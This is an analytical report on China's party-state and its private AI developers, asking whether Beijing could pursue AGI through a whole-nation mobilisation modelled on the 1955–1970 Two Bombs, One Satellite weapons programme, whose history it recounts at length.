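# China's new-type whole-nation system and the Two Bombs, One Satellite precedent for a national AGI programme

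## China's party-state, its AI companies and the idea of a national AGI programme

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that matches or exceeds people at nearly all cognitive work. Several Chinese companies have named it as their goal. Could Beijing develop AGI the way it developed the atomic bomb? The method would be the whole-nation system (*juguo tizhi*), which concentrates the country's people, money and institutions on one goal that the leadership chooses. Xi Jinping's government has revived it in a "new-type" version meant to make use of markets and private firms. The standard example used to show that the system works is Two Bombs, One Satellite, the official name for the programmes that gave China nuclear weapons, ballistic missiles and a first satellite between 1955 and 1970.

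The obvious difficulty is that the people who built the bomb worked for the state, while most of the people who train China's best AI models work for private companies. Still, the state owns the electricity grid, the telephone networks, a great deal of data-centre space and a good part of chip manufacturing. Since June 2026 it has also owned a small stake in DeepSeek, China's best-known AI developer.

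### Who can give orders to whom

China has two hierarchies, the Communist Party and the government, and the Party stands above the government at every level. A Party congress meets every five years and formally elects a Central Committee of about 200 full members. The Central Committee then elects the Politburo, which has about two dozen members, and the Politburo's Standing Committee, which Xi leads as general secretary. In practice, the Politburo and its Standing Committee make the decisions and the larger bodies ratify them. The Central Committee usually meets once a year, and its published decisions matter mainly because every official below it has to act on them.

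The central commissions are Party bodies that sit between the Politburo and the ministries, and each covers one field. Many began as informal "leading small groups". *China's Techno-Industrial Strategy in the Xi Era* (DiPippo, Sine and Lenain, 2026), a study for the American research organisation RAND, traces how the leadership turned several of these groups into standing commissions with permanent offices in 2018, then added a Central Financial Commission and a Central Science and Technology Commission in 2023. A commission sets priorities and can summon ministers, but it does not run laboratories or sign contracts.

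That work belongs to the government, led by the State Council, the premier's cabinet. Three of its agencies matter most here. The National Development and Reform Commission draws up plans and reviews large projects. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology handles manufacturing and applied technology. The State-owned Assets Supervision and Administration Commission, or SASAC, acts as owner of the central government's big state companies, which numbered 100 in July 2025. The Chinese Academy of Sciences, a state research organisation with about a hundred institutes, also answers to the State Council.

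The Politburo can therefore send an order through a commission and a ministry to a state-owned enterprise or an academy institute, and no one along the way is entitled to refuse it. The Party appoints the heads of these organisations and can remove them. In state-owned enterprises, the Party secretary normally also chairs the board.

Local government is one of two kinds of organisation that fit badly into this chain. A province has the same rank as a ministry, so a ministry cannot simply command it. DiPippo and colleagues find that local planning and industry departments still answer mainly to local leaders, whose promotions depend heavily on economic growth. This leads to a great deal of duplication. In July 2025 Xi complained that AI and computing power had become standard items on local project lists, and asked, "Should every province in the country be doing so?"

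The other is the private company, which has no superior in the hierarchy. The Party can replace the chairman of China Mobile with a personnel notice, but it has no such procedure for the founder of DeepSeek. It influences private companies indirectly, through regulation, Party cells inside firms, official designations that open access to finance, and "golden shares", small state stakes with special rights. DiPippo and colleagues see this division as deliberate. In their reading, Beijing reserves upstream, capital-intensive and security-sensitive industries for state-owned enterprises and delegates fast-moving ones, including AI, to private firms, because state-owned enterprises have been less efficient and less innovative.

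### What a frontier model is and what it takes to train one

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, so the models that qualify change as new ones come out, whereas AGI is, at least in principle, a fixed standard. The distinction is easily lost in Chinese because the term for AGI, *tongyong rengong zhineng*, can also mean just "general-purpose AI". Compute is the processing power that developers use to train and run models, supplied by specialised chips in data centres.

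To train a frontier model, a developer adjusts its parameters, the internal numbers that determine its answers, until it performs well on an enormous body of text, code and practice tasks. Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. Training takes tens of thousands of chips running together for weeks or months, and enough power for a small city. The data come from the internet, paid specialists and, increasingly, other models. Few people have the necessary skills, and much of what they know about keeping a large training run stable is not in any textbook. Money buys less compute in China than elsewhere because the United States restricts exports of advanced chips. According to 智东西's *刚刚，梁文锋千亿融资细节曝光* (2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information, the price of a server with eight of Nvidia's B300 chips rose from about 15 million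 to 19 million yuan over four months in 2026, more than five times the price in most countries. DeepSeek raised 105.5 billion yuan (about $16 billion) in the same months. At the higher price, that would buy about 44,000 chips, with nothing left for buildings, electricity or salaries.

### The companies and their owners

Six developers account for most of China's frontier work in late 2026.

| Developer | Main models | Who owns it |
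|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek (Hangzhou) | DeepSeek V4 | Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, has control; outside investors since June 2026 |
| Moonshot AI (Beijing) | Kimi | Founders and private investors |
| Zhipu, also called Z.ai (Beijing) | GLM | Public shareholders since January 2026 |
| MiniMax (Shanghai) | MiniMax | Public shareholders, through a Hong Kong listing |
| Alibaba (Hangzhou) | Qwen | Public shareholders, through New York and Hong Kong listings |
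| ByteDance (Beijing) | Doubao | Global investment funds, founders and staff |

None of the six is a state-owned enterprise, but state bodies have invested in at least two of them. Investment funds owned by several Chinese cities backed Zhipu before its listing, and a state entity has held 1 percent of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary since 2021, with a seat on the board. The start-ups are now large companies. Jiang (2026), in *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry*, gave mid-June values of $95 billion for Zhipu, $30 billion for Moonshot and $17.7 billion for MiniMax.

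The field is also still growing. Three well-known companies from other parts of the technology industry have begun to build their own language models, according to The Information's *China’s AI Model Race Is Just Getting More Crowded*, which likens this to Apple, Epic Games and DoorDash doing so in America. Xiaomi, which makes phones and cars, is already close to the front. In October, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro had to pass Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro, among other models, to approach the top of the open-weight rankings (Franzen, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*).

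At least three of these companies say they are pursuing AGI. An internal letter at Moonshot set the goal of overtaking the leading foreign developers and becoming the world's top AGI company, and Zhipu has a two-year plan to climb what it calls the highest peak of AGI, according to 张 (2026) in the Beijing News article *从追赶到“摸高”，中国大模型的AGI征途*. Liang told prospective DeepSeek investors in May that the company cared only about making models more intelligent, one of Jiang's sources said. These statements were made to staff and investors, who tend to welcome ambition, and they don't commit any of the companies to a date.

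The state's role in funding DeepSeek grew within five months. The company had never taken outside money until June 2026. In its first round, Liang himself put in about 20 billion of the roughly 50 billion yuan, despite speculation that the China Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, the state's main chip fund, would lead. The internet company Tencent added about 10 billion and the battery maker CATL about 5 billion, while state investors supplied 2 percent. In the second round, which closed in October, state investors supplied 27 percent. China Mobile, China Telecom, the insurer China Life and the investment banks CICC and Citic Securities put in between 2 and 8 billion yuan each, and the national AI fund added 1 billion, the same as in the first round.

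The state's stake in DeepSeek looks small in the ownership records, although The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding* gave the state-backed institutions equal billing with the technology companies. All the second-round investors together hold 17.3 percent of DeepSeek, at a valuation of 615.5 billion yuan, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser*. If stakes are proportional to contributions, the state's part of that is less than 5 percent of the company. The money went into a holding partnership whose members have no votes in DeepSeek, as 郑 (2026) explains in *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？*. The same was true of the first round, except for the national AI fund. DeepSeek is now preparing to list on Shanghai's STAR Market, an exchange for technology companies. For the moment, the state has bought a financial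 interest in the company with very little formal power over it, though a state-owned telephone company may not need a vote to make the state's wishes known.

### What the state owns further down

The state plays a larger role in the infrastructure that AI depends on than in developing the models themselves. State-owned enterprises dominate electricity and telecommunications, and the state-owned telecom companies are also big operators of data centres. China Telecom had 563,000 server cabinets at the end of 2023, and by 2025 China Mobile had data centres at every hub of the national computing network. A private developer in China will therefore often buy its power and data-centre space from state-owned companies.

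The chip industry is a mix of state-backed and private companies. DiPippo and colleagues describe a pattern in which state-backed companies build the expensive foundations, such as fabrication plants, and private ones do much of the design. SMIC, the country's leading contract chipmaker, is state-owned, and CXMT, the leading maker of memory chips, grew with money from the city of Hefei. The main designers of Chinese AI chips are private companies: Huawei, through its subsidiary HiSilicon, and Cambricon, which came out of an institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Investment flows in both directions between the state-backed and private companies. SMIC and CXMT both invested in DeepSeek's second round, which gives two chipmakers a stake in a company that badly needs chips.

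Direct state money for AI is modest next to what private companies can raise. In October 2025 SASAC launched a fund of 51 billion yuan, backed by central state-owned enterprises, for AI, quantum technology and other strategic industries. A year later, DeepSeek alone raised twice that amount.

### The distance from the best American models

Most leading Chinese developers release their models with open weights, so anyone can download and run them. The leading American companies keep their best models closed and sell access to them. The gap between open and closed models is therefore a fair, if imperfect, measure of the gap between China and the United States. It leaves out the models that Alibaba and ByteDance keep closed.

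The newest estimate is that the best open-weight model trails closed models by about three months. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the lag as the time since a publicly available closed model first reached the open-weight model's score on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, a scale for comparing models over time. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, with 337 points. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, and its successor, Fable 5.2, had 368 points. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

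The lag depends a good deal on the date chosen, because it grows by a day every day until the next release. It was 64 days on 4 November, when Moonshot published the weights, but 52 days on 23 October, when customers could first use the model over the internet. On that first day, a different index from the same testing firm placed Kimi ahead of every American model except Claude Opus 5.5 (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*).

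The lag also depends on the skill. *Open-weight models*, a series of measurements by the American research group Epoch AI, put the lag in cybersecurity at six to seven months on 16 October 2026, with Zhipu's GLM-5.3 as the best open model. In September the group found a lag of about seven months on a visual reasoning test that uses photographs of half-assembled furniture. Its last overall average, from May, was four months. The gap in cybersecurity has been shrinking. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), put it at four to seven months for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with six to ten through most of 2025.

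The shorter estimates may understate how far open models lag. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with secret ones. Developers can tune a model to a public test, either on purpose or because the questions have leaked into the training data. Three months is therefore better treated as the low end of a range that extends to about ten months.

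All of these figures compare publicly available models. Raschka points out that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models. That applies to Moonshot and DeepSeek as much as to Anthropic and OpenAI, and no published measurement shows which country's laboratories are holding back more.

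## How China built the bomb, the missile and the satellite, 1955 to 1970

In 1955 China was about ten years behind the United States in nuclear weapons, a far longer lag than it has in AI today. It had few nuclear physicists, no reactor and no way to enrich uranium. Over the next fifteen years it exploded an atomic bomb (1964), fired a missile with a live nuclear warhead (1966), exploded a hydrogen bomb (1967) and put a satellite into orbit (1970).

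The official name, "Two Bombs, One Satellite", dates from 1999. On 18 September, shortly before the fiftieth anniversary of the People's Republic, the leadership awarded medals of that name to 23 scientists, as Wang Gong (2025) recounts in *Formation process and contemporary value of "Two Bombs and One Satellite" spirit*. The English is confusing because the Chinese word *dan* covers both bombs and missiles. The phrase originally meant the atomic bomb, the missile and the satellite, and later also covered the hydrogen bomb, according to The Paper's *冷战时代的中国如何造出“两弹一星”* (2015), a report on a lecture by the historian Wang Zuoyue. While they were under way, the projects had code numbers: 02 for the nuclear weapons programme, 596 for the first bomb and 09 for the nuclear submarine, a sister project that the name doesn't cover.

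### The decision of January 1955

In September 1954 Chinese artillery shelled Jinmen, an island held by Taiwan's Nationalist government, and the United States threatened China with a nuclear attack. The next month Mao Zedong, who had called the atomic bomb a "paper tiger" in 1946, asked the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, for help with nuclear weapons. Khrushchev advised him to spend the money on the economy and rely on Soviet protection, and offered only a small research reactor. This account comes from Shen and Xia's *Between Aid and Restriction* (2012), which draws on Chinese and Russian archives.

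Prospectors had found uranium in Liaoning and Guangxi. On 15 January 1955 the Party's Secretariat heard reports from the minister of geology, his deputy Liu Jie and the physicist Qian Sanqiang, and approved a nuclear weapons programme. Mao told the meeting that China could succeed with or without Soviet help.

Few officials understood atomic energy. Zhou Enlai, the premier, admitted to the State Council on 31 January that he and his colleagues had recognised only some of the terms in earlier talks with the scientists. He asked the minister of higher education whether he understood atomic energy, and when the minister said no, Zhou told him to sit in on lectures. Zhou thought China would need at least 300 to 500 specialists. He wanted physicists to leave university administration and return to research, including a deputy dean at Zhejiang University whom Beijing had long been trying to transfer.

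The transfers soon became much larger. In April 1956 the Central Committee told departments across the country to give up 1,895 cadres (officials and professionals on the state payroll) and 5,055 workers, and to have them all in place by July. The planning authorities also assigned 2,462 new university graduates and 760 technical school graduates. In November the government set up a ministry for the nuclear industry under a cover name, which from 1958 was the Second Ministry of Machine Building.

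### The twelve-year plan

The government also drew up its first national science plan in 1956, to run until 1967. According to Wang Zuoyue, roughly a thousand scientists sent in what they saw as the central problems of their fields, by letter or questionnaire. More than 600 scientists then stayed in hotels and argued day and night until they had turned several hundred problems into a plan. After the ministries and provinces had commented, a delegation took the draft to Moscow with thousands of pages of technical notes, and several hundred Soviet experts wrote about a thousand pages of comments. China was using the plan to decide which projects it most wanted the Soviet Union to support.

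Atomic energy came first among the plan's twelve research priorities. It was listed only as "peaceful use", but the bomb was implicit, as Chen Yue (2025) explains in *Tackling crucial scientific and technical research tasks guaranteed by national system*. The Chinese Academy of Sciences had prepared its own plan, organised by scientific discipline, but the national plan was organised around state tasks. This principle became the slogan "tasks lead disciplines" (*renwu dai xueke*). Qian Sanqiang suggested a second slogan, that disciplines should also drive the plan, but the leadership did not adopt it. Some scientists worried, with reason, that basic research would suffer.

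### What the Soviet Union supplied, and what it kept back

Soviet nuclear help began with civilian research. Under an agreement of April 1955, Soviet engineers helped build a 7,000-kilowatt research reactor and a cyclotron, a type of particle accelerator, at Tuoli outside Beijing. Both were running by the summer of 1958. More than 130 Chinese scientists worked at the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research at Dubna, near Moscow, and China paid a fifth of the institute's costs.

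The Soviet Union was slower to help with weapons. When China asked for a complete missile programme in 1956, Soviet leaders offered places for 50 students and some teaching materials. Nie Rongzhen, the marshal in charge of the missile work, was "very disappointed". In March 1957 the Soviets added two sample R-1 missiles, copies of the German V-2.

In June 1957, Khrushchev's rivals in the Soviet leadership tried to remove him, and Mao backed him. On 15 October, the Soviet Union signed an agreement promising China most of what it wanted: a teaching model of an atomic bomb with blueprints, equipment to enrich uranium, the uranium compound needed to start the plant, and sample missiles. Shen and Xia see this as Khrushchev's repayment for Mao's political support. The timing fits their reading well, although Khrushchev never put the bargain in writing.

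Missiles arrived first, in December 1957, when two trains brought R-2 missiles and their equipment to the Chinese border in 60 railway cars, along with 103 Soviet instructors. By the following July, the instructors and their first Chinese pupils had trained 1,357 soldiers. The Soviet army had already retired the R-2, but Qian Xuesen, the American-trained engineer who ran the missile academy, told the soldiers that it was a teaching tool that would save them wasted effort.

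Soviet bomb specialists could each lecture only on their own part of a 1951 design, and many were afraid of saying too much. One who stayed at the Chinese weapons institute became known there as "the mute monk who recited no scriptures", according to Zhang Suochun's *试论秦元勋教授在“两弹”突破中的贡献*, an account of the mathematician Qin Yuanxun's part in the work.

Relations with Moscow soured in the summer of 1958, when China shelled Jinmen again without consulting the Soviets. Khrushchev feared that Mao would drag him into a war with the United States. He was also angry that China took months to hand over an American Sidewinder missile that had landed there without exploding, and that a crucial part of its guidance system was missing. According to one Soviet account, the promised bomb model sat in sealed railway cars for about half a year because no order came to send it.

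The Soviet Union never delivered the bomb design. In a letter of 20 June 1959, its leaders suspended delivery, saying it might wreck their test-ban talks with the West. They added that China would need at least two years to produce the material for a bomb and would not need the design before then. The Chinese code-named their bomb project 596, after the year and month of the letter. In July, Zhou Enlai told the nuclear ministry that China would start from the beginning and build the bomb in eight years.

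The last Soviet nuclear specialists left China on 23 August 1960, taking important blueprints with them. Of the 30 nuclear industrial projects the Soviet Union had promised to help with, only nine were complete by September, and another nine had to shut down for lack of equipment and materials. Russian sources give the number of Soviet specialists who had worked on the programme as 640, while a former Chinese vice-minister remembered more than 1,000. Shen and Xia conclude that China could not have tested a bomb in 1964 without the Soviet agreements, though historians dispute how much of the success to credit to Moscow and how much to Chinese organisation.

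### Whether to stop

The Soviet specialists left during a famine. The Great Leap Forward, Mao's campaign to industrialise China rapidly, had wrecked farming, and tens of millions of people died between 1959 and 1961. The campaign had also reached nuclear science. The Chinese Academy of Sciences had opened branch institutes in Xi'an, Wuhan, Guangzhou and elsewhere under the slogan that everyone should take part in atomic research. In 1961 and 1962 the government merged most of this work into a few institutes.

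In the summer of 1961, officials at a defence-industry conference in Beidaihe argued over whether to suspend the bomb and missile programmes too. Those in favour pointed out that the programmes took money, materials and engineers from an economy that could not feed its people, and that the army also needed conventional weapons. Nie Rongzhen argued for going on, and Chen Yi, the foreign minister, said that China should build the weapons even if it had to pawn its trousers. The leadership kept both programmes. Huang Yin-shan (2023), in *Whole Nation System and Top-level Decision*, places the dispute within a longer rivalry in the army over policy and resources. She also suggests that Mao trusted the people running the bomb project, who had proved loyal and competent over the years.

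China kept its nuclear programme going after the Soviet specialists left by cutting back the number of projects. It had been building separate production lines for enriched uranium and plutonium, the two bomb materials. When the specialists left, the enrichment plant at Lanzhou was nearly finished, while the plutonium reactor was only a hole in the ground with a concrete base. The ministry concentrated on the uranium line and stopped construction on the plutonium line, according to JPRS's *Selections From 'China Today'* (1988), an American government translation of the official Chinese nuclear history. The submarine reactor was also dropped from the construction plan, although a small team continued to work on the design.

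### The order of 16 July 1961

That same summer, the Chinese Communist Party Central Committee (1961) issued an order to "further narrow the scope of activity, concentrate our strength". It sent the order to the planning and economic commissions, the military, the trade unions and the Party groups inside the ministries. The order shows how mobilisation worked on paper, since almost every item transferred something from another organisation to the Second Ministry.

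| Who had to provide it | What the Second Ministry received |
|---|---|
| Various departments, through the Party's personnel office | 86 senior scientists and engineers, 14 factory and mine directors and Party secretaries, and 78 lower-ranking officials, by October |
| Third Ministry of Machine Building | A technical industrial school |
| Ministry of Electric Power | A mid-level technical school |
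| Coal Ministry | An experienced team for sinking mine shafts |
| First Ministry of Machine Building | Several well-established equipment and instrument factories |
| Health Ministry | About 20 medical researchers and 30 senior doctors, and the use of a Beijing hospital |
| Trade union federation | A fairly large sanatorium |

Two universities, in Xi'an and Shanghai, also had to set aside departments to train nuclear specialists, and the ministry got first call on students.

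The order named fewer than 250 people, compared with nearly 7,000 in the transfers of 1956, and specified no sum of money. In 1961 the programme lacked senior engineers, capable managers and working factories. In a planned economy, a ministry could not get these from another ministry by offering more money, so someone above both had to move them.

Other clauses gave the Second Ministry priority in the planning system. It could deal directly with selected factories, which had to put its needs first, and all its freight travelled as military transport. It also had its own account for medicines in the Health Ministry's supply plan.

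At least some of the order was carried out. Jiang Xiaosheng (2025), a former Party official at a uranium plant, writes in *Practice, characteristics, and implications of national science and technology system* that the coal industry supplied mining teams and shaft-sinking techniques. The official history describes strong support from across the country after the order.

### Making the uranium and designing the bomb

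Only about 0.7 percent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the kind the bomb needed. To raise the share above 90 percent, the Lanzhou plant turned uranium into a gas, uranium hexafluoride, and pumped it through membranes full of microscopic holes. The lighter uranium-235 gets through slightly faster. Each pass enriches the gas only a little, so the plant needed thousands of separating machines in a row.

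The Soviet Union had promised the first supply of uranium hexafluoride gas. Without it, two Chinese institutes built small, improvised plants to make their own while construction of the proper factory continued. The staff called this "riding a donkey while looking for a horse". The institutes designed and built the plant for the first stage in three months, and in December 1960 they produced hexafluoride that met the specifications.

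Other missing supplies took longer to replace. The gas is so corrosive that the machines needed a special fluorine-based lubricant. Chinese chemists had only brief reports of how foreigners made it, so they tried one process after another on oil samples from across the country. The membranes were even harder to replace. The Soviet side had kept them secret and stopped supplying them in 1960, so a team under the metallurgist Wu Ziliang had to work out how to make them without documents, as Wang Gong relates. On 14 January 1964 the plant produced its first uranium pure enough for a bomb.

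Design work went on at the same time. In January 1960 Deng Xiaoping, then the Party's general secretary, approved the transfer of 105 senior and mid-level specialists to the weapons institute in Beijing, and each was told when and where to report. The institute learned from published foreign material that there were two ways to set off a bomb. A gun-type bomb fires one piece of uranium into another. An implosion bomb uses shaped explosives to squeeze a core evenly from all sides, which is harder to do but takes less uranium. Zhang Suochun writes that the institute chose implosion because it had so little uranium.

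The institute had no test ground and borrowed a firing range from the army's engineers. The researchers were hungry, and they did much of the arithmetic on a hand-cranked calculator. Cheng Kaijia, a physicist from Nanjing University, produced the first good estimate of the temperature and pressure at the centre of the explosion, according to Science and Technology Daily (2014). By the end of 1962 the theorists understood the process well enough to start work on a device.

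### The Central Special Commission

By then the problem was coordination. Since 1955 the leadership had created a three-man leading group, an aviation commission, the nuclear ministry, two science commissions, and both a military committee and a government office for the defence industry. Each had authority over part of the work, but none could settle a dispute between, say, the chemical industry and the army.

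In 1962 the Second Ministry proposed to test a bomb by 1964, and Luo Ruiqing, the army's chief of staff, proposed a top-level body to oversee the work. Mao approved on 3 November with the instruction to "coordinate vigorously". The Central Special Commission began work on 17 November, although the Central Committee's formal decision did not come until 14 December. The commission is the model Chinese writers most often cite for later Party commissions on technology, including the one Xi set up in 2023.

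Zhou Enlai chaired the committee, which had fifteen members. The seven vice-premiers included Li Fuchun, Li Xiannian and Bo Yibo, who ran the state plan, the finances and the economic commission respectively, as well as Nie for science and Luo for the military. The seven members of ministerial rank included the heads of the nuclear, metallurgical, chemical and machine-building industries. The people who would have to carry out a decision were therefore usually in the room when Zhou made it, which left them few excuses for failing to do so.

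Chen Yue lists four tasks for the commission: directing the nuclear industry and weapons research, making other organisations cooperate, checking on plans and progress, and moving people, materials and money as needed. It was an executive body with a small office for daily business. Each meeting dealt with specific problems, and Zhou could summon whoever was responsible.

Uranium mining shows how quickly the commission worked. The Second Ministry reported in January 1963 that the mines were holding up the rest of the industry. In March the commission made eight decisions that dealt with the most urgent problems.

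It met every two or three months on average between its second meeting, on 29 November 1962, and its ninth, in September 1964. Ministries, institutes and factories did the work between meetings. At the second meeting, it ruled that the atomic bomb came before every other advanced weapon.

### The first test

The commission controlled the test directly. In April 1964 it set up a command department under Zhang Aiping, a general and commission member, who reported straight to Zhou. In August Zhang ran a rehearsal with all the components and sent the results to Zhou's office over a special telephone line from the test site at Lop Nur, in the Xinjiang desert. These details come from an excerpt of the political scientist M. Taylor Fravel's book *Active Defense*, which ThePrint published as *The story of how China tested its first nuclear bomb & called it 'Miss Qiu'*.

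At the ninth meeting, on 16 and 17 September, one group wanted to test in October and another wanted to wait until spring. Zhou took both options to Mao, who said, "since it will scare people, let's do it earlier". Only eight people were to know the date in advance. Zhou also made up a telephone code in which the bomb was "Miss Qiu", the tower was her dressing table and the detonator was her braid.

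Zhou Enlai told the other leaders that everything was ready in a letter written at 1:30 a.m. on 11 October 1964 (Zhou 1964, *Letter from Zhou Enlai to Mao Zedong, et al., on the Nuclear Explosion*). Top leaders had made nearly every decision until then, but Zhou proposed letting the commanders at the site choose the time of the explosion, between 15 and 20 October, depending on the weather. He put Luo in charge of the air defences and made Liu Jie, by now the nuclear minister, responsible for secrecy and for moving documents and equipment, apparently in case of an attack.

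The bomb exploded on 16 October 1964. The government announced the same day that China would never be the first to use nuclear weapons.

### The missile, the hydrogen bomb and the satellite

Soon after the test, Zhou gave Zhang the next three goals, all of which China met: to drop a bomb from an aircraft in 1965, to put a nuclear warhead on a missile in 1966 and to test a hydrogen bomb in 1967.

The missile programme began with a copy of the Soviet R-2, which China launched on 5 November 1960, less than three months after the Soviet nuclear specialists had left. The first missile of Chinese design, the Dongfeng-2, crashed in March 1962 and did not fly successfully until June 1964. On 27 October 1966 China launched an improved version with a live nuclear warhead, although a failure in flight could have dropped the weapon on Chinese territory along the route. The missile flew about 900 kilometres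 across northwestern China, and the warhead exploded over Lop Nur.

A hydrogen bomb uses a fission explosion to set off the fusion of light atoms, and can be hundreds of times more powerful than a fission bomb. Two groups at the Institute of Atomic Energy began research on it under Qian Sanqiang in the early 1960s, well before China's first atomic test, according to Tsinghua University Press's biography of him. China tested a hydrogen bomb on 17 June 1967, two years and eight months after its first atomic bomb. Jiang Xiaosheng compares this with four years for the Soviet Union, four years and seven months for Britain, seven years and four months for the United States, and eight and a half years for France. The ranking is right, but the Soviet figure counts a 1953 device that many specialists do not regard as a true hydrogen bomb. China also had the advantage of knowing from the start that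 such a weapon was possible.

The satellite had the lowest priority of the three. Mao called for one in May 1958, a few months after the Soviet Union launched the first, but China could not afford it during the famine. China revived the plan in 1965, and the Central Special Commission turned to missiles and satellites once the bombs worked. On 24 April 1970 a rocket based on a military missile launched Dongfanghong-1, which weighed 173 kilograms and broadcast the song "The East Is Red".

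### The scientists

Of the 23 scientists who received medals in 1999, 21 had studied or worked abroad: ten in the United States, six in Britain, two in Germany, two in the Soviet Union and one in France. The exceptions were Yu Min, a leading theorist of the hydrogen bomb, and Qian Ji, a satellite engineer. Most of the people who worked under these 23 were young graduates of Chinese universities.

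Many of the senior scientists came home in the first years of the People's Republic. Wang Gong reports that 1,536 highly educated people returned from Western countries in six years, two-thirds of them from the United States. Qian Sanqiang, who had earned his doctorate in the Curie laboratory in Paris, had already returned in 1948. Deng Jiaxian, who later led the theoretical design of the bomb, sailed from San Francisco in August 1950, nine days after receiving his doctorate. Qian Xuesen had meant to take the same ship, but the American authorities seized his luggage and kept him in the country for five years. He arrived in China in October 1955 and was running the missile academy a year later.

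The scientists who returned from abroad also brought experience in planning research. In the 1940s Qian Xuesen had helped write a multi-volume plan for the American air force's future research. His biographer Iris Chang, cited by Wang Zuoyue, observed that it has a good deal in common with China's twelve-year plan. Large parts of the Chinese plan remain secret, so the resemblance is hard to test.

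The next generation trained in the Soviet Union, which took 8,357 of the 9,594 students China sent abroad between 1951 and 1964. Supporting one student for a year cost about as much as 30 farming households earned.

Some of these people gave up their own research for the work. Cheng Kaijia disappeared from academic life for decades. Wang Chengshu, a physicist who had returned from the United States in 1956, changed fields three times at the state's request and ended up in uranium enrichment. The chemist Huang Yaozeng was trying to synthesise an antibiotic when he had to switch to weapons work, and he said that dropping the project felt like losing a son. He took two-thirds of the Institute of Organic Chemistry into the weapons work with him.

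### How large it was, and what it cost

Jiang Xiaosheng counts 26 ministries and commissions, 20 provinces and more than 900 factories, research institutes and universities that took part in building the atomic bomb. The First Ministry of Machine Building alone put nearly 300 enterprises to work on nuclear equipment. Chen Yue credits the Chinese Academy of Sciences with more than 300 research tasks at over 30 institutes. The Institute of Atomic Energy transferred out 914 of its own scientists and technicians between 1959 and mid-1965 and trained another 1,706 people for the nuclear ministry.

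In these figures, a factory that made one valve counts the same as the Lanzhou plant, so they show how widely the work spread rather than how many people did it. The total workforce is harder to establish. For comparison, the Manhattan Project, which built the American bomb, employed well over 100,000 people.

The cost is just as uncertain. Jiang says that China spent far less than the roughly $2 billion the United States spent between 1942 and 1945, but he gives no Chinese figure. In *China Builds the Bomb* (1988), the standard Western history, John Lewis and Xue Litai estimated the cost from 1955 to 1964 at about 10.7 billion yuan in 1957 prices, or some $4.1 billion. That is more than the Manhattan Project cost, even after allowing for inflation. Their estimate covers a decade and includes building an industry from almost nothing, and the dollar total depends on an official exchange rate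 of about 2.6 yuan to the dollar rather than a market rate. Still, it makes the claim that the bomb was cheap hard to accept.

Any figure in yuan also leaves out much of what the programme required. It took schools, factories and engineers from other ministries without paying for them, and it paid people little for hardship. Jiang recalls with pride that staff in the deserts and mountains asked for no overtime or hardship pay, and that people who were transferred reported on the day they were due. He is a loyal insider, but the workforce he describes had little power to refuse.

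The bomb programme's most serious harm, which nobody can calculate, came from diverting engineers, steel and hospital beds from a starving country between 1959 and 1961. Grain exports and false harvest reports did far more to cause the famine than the nuclear programme did. Cancelling the programme would not have ended the famine, but the leaders knew about the hunger when they chose to continue.

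Civilian nuclear research suffered as well. Chen Yue finds that work on power stations, medicine and agriculture stopped or shrank as soon as the weapons became urgent. China did not connect a nuclear power station to its grid until 1991.

Conditions at the sites were hard. More than 2,000 soldiers, officials and workers reached the weapons base in Qinghai in February 1959 and lived in tents, where the water froze in their washbasins. The leadership expected radiation to be a danger, since the 1961 order provided for a radiological health bureau, doctors, a hospital and a sanatorium. Cheng Kaijia later went into underground test tunnels himself to see what the explosions had done. Little reliable information is public about the radiation doses that miners, soldiers and people living downwind in Xinjiang received.

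### The Cultural Revolution

In 1966 Mao launched the Cultural Revolution, a campaign against supposed enemies inside the Party and among the educated. Nie Rongzhen tried to keep it out of the missile and nuclear test bases and partly succeeded. In March 1967 he reported that most defence research institutes were paralysed. He asked to put them under military control, and Mao agreed.

The hydrogen bomb was ready on time, but the nuclear submarine fell behind schedule. Two years after breaking ground for its test reactor, builders had finished only the earthworks for the main building and none of the fourteen laboratories. Work sped up after the Central Military Commission issued a special letter in August 1967 and Mao sent in troops the following year. The reactor began its power tests in July 1970.

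Protection from senior leaders did not save everyone. In June 1968 a mob from a rival faction beat Yao Tongbin to death. He had trained in Britain and was the missile programme's leading expert on materials. That October Zhao Jiuzhang, a German-trained physicist who had pressed the government to restart the satellite project, killed himself after months of persecution. China launched the satellite eighteen months later. Both men were among the 23 people the government honoured in 1999.

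## Competing explanations of why the weapons programme succeeded

Historians and officials disagree about why the weapons programme succeeded, and the answer matters to anyone who wants to repeat it. If it succeeded because the state concentrated money and people on it, a government can do that again. If it succeeded because of Soviet equipment, or a few dozen physicists with foreign doctorates, a government that lacks these would first have to find a substitute.

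### Concentrated resources

The official explanation is that a socialist state can pool its resources for a great task. In a 2016 speech to China's leading scientists, quoted in *China's Competitive Model for Strategic Science, Technology, and Innovation Development* (Cheung, 2025), Xi called this the country's greatest advantage and a "magic weapon". Jiang Xiaosheng, a former Party official at a uranium plant, describes five research armies (industry, the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the universities, the defence institutes and local organisations) fighting a "war of annihilation" against the technical problems. In Jiang's view, nothing else in the programme better displayed the superiority of socialism.

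The evidence that the Party concentrated resources is strong. It moved thousands of people in 1956, and in 1961 it took factories, schools and doctors from other ministries. The state's science and technology budget grew more than sixfold in one year, to almost $100 million in 1956, according to *Why Was The Chinese Nuclear Program So Efficient?*, an article reviewing the Western literature on the bomb.

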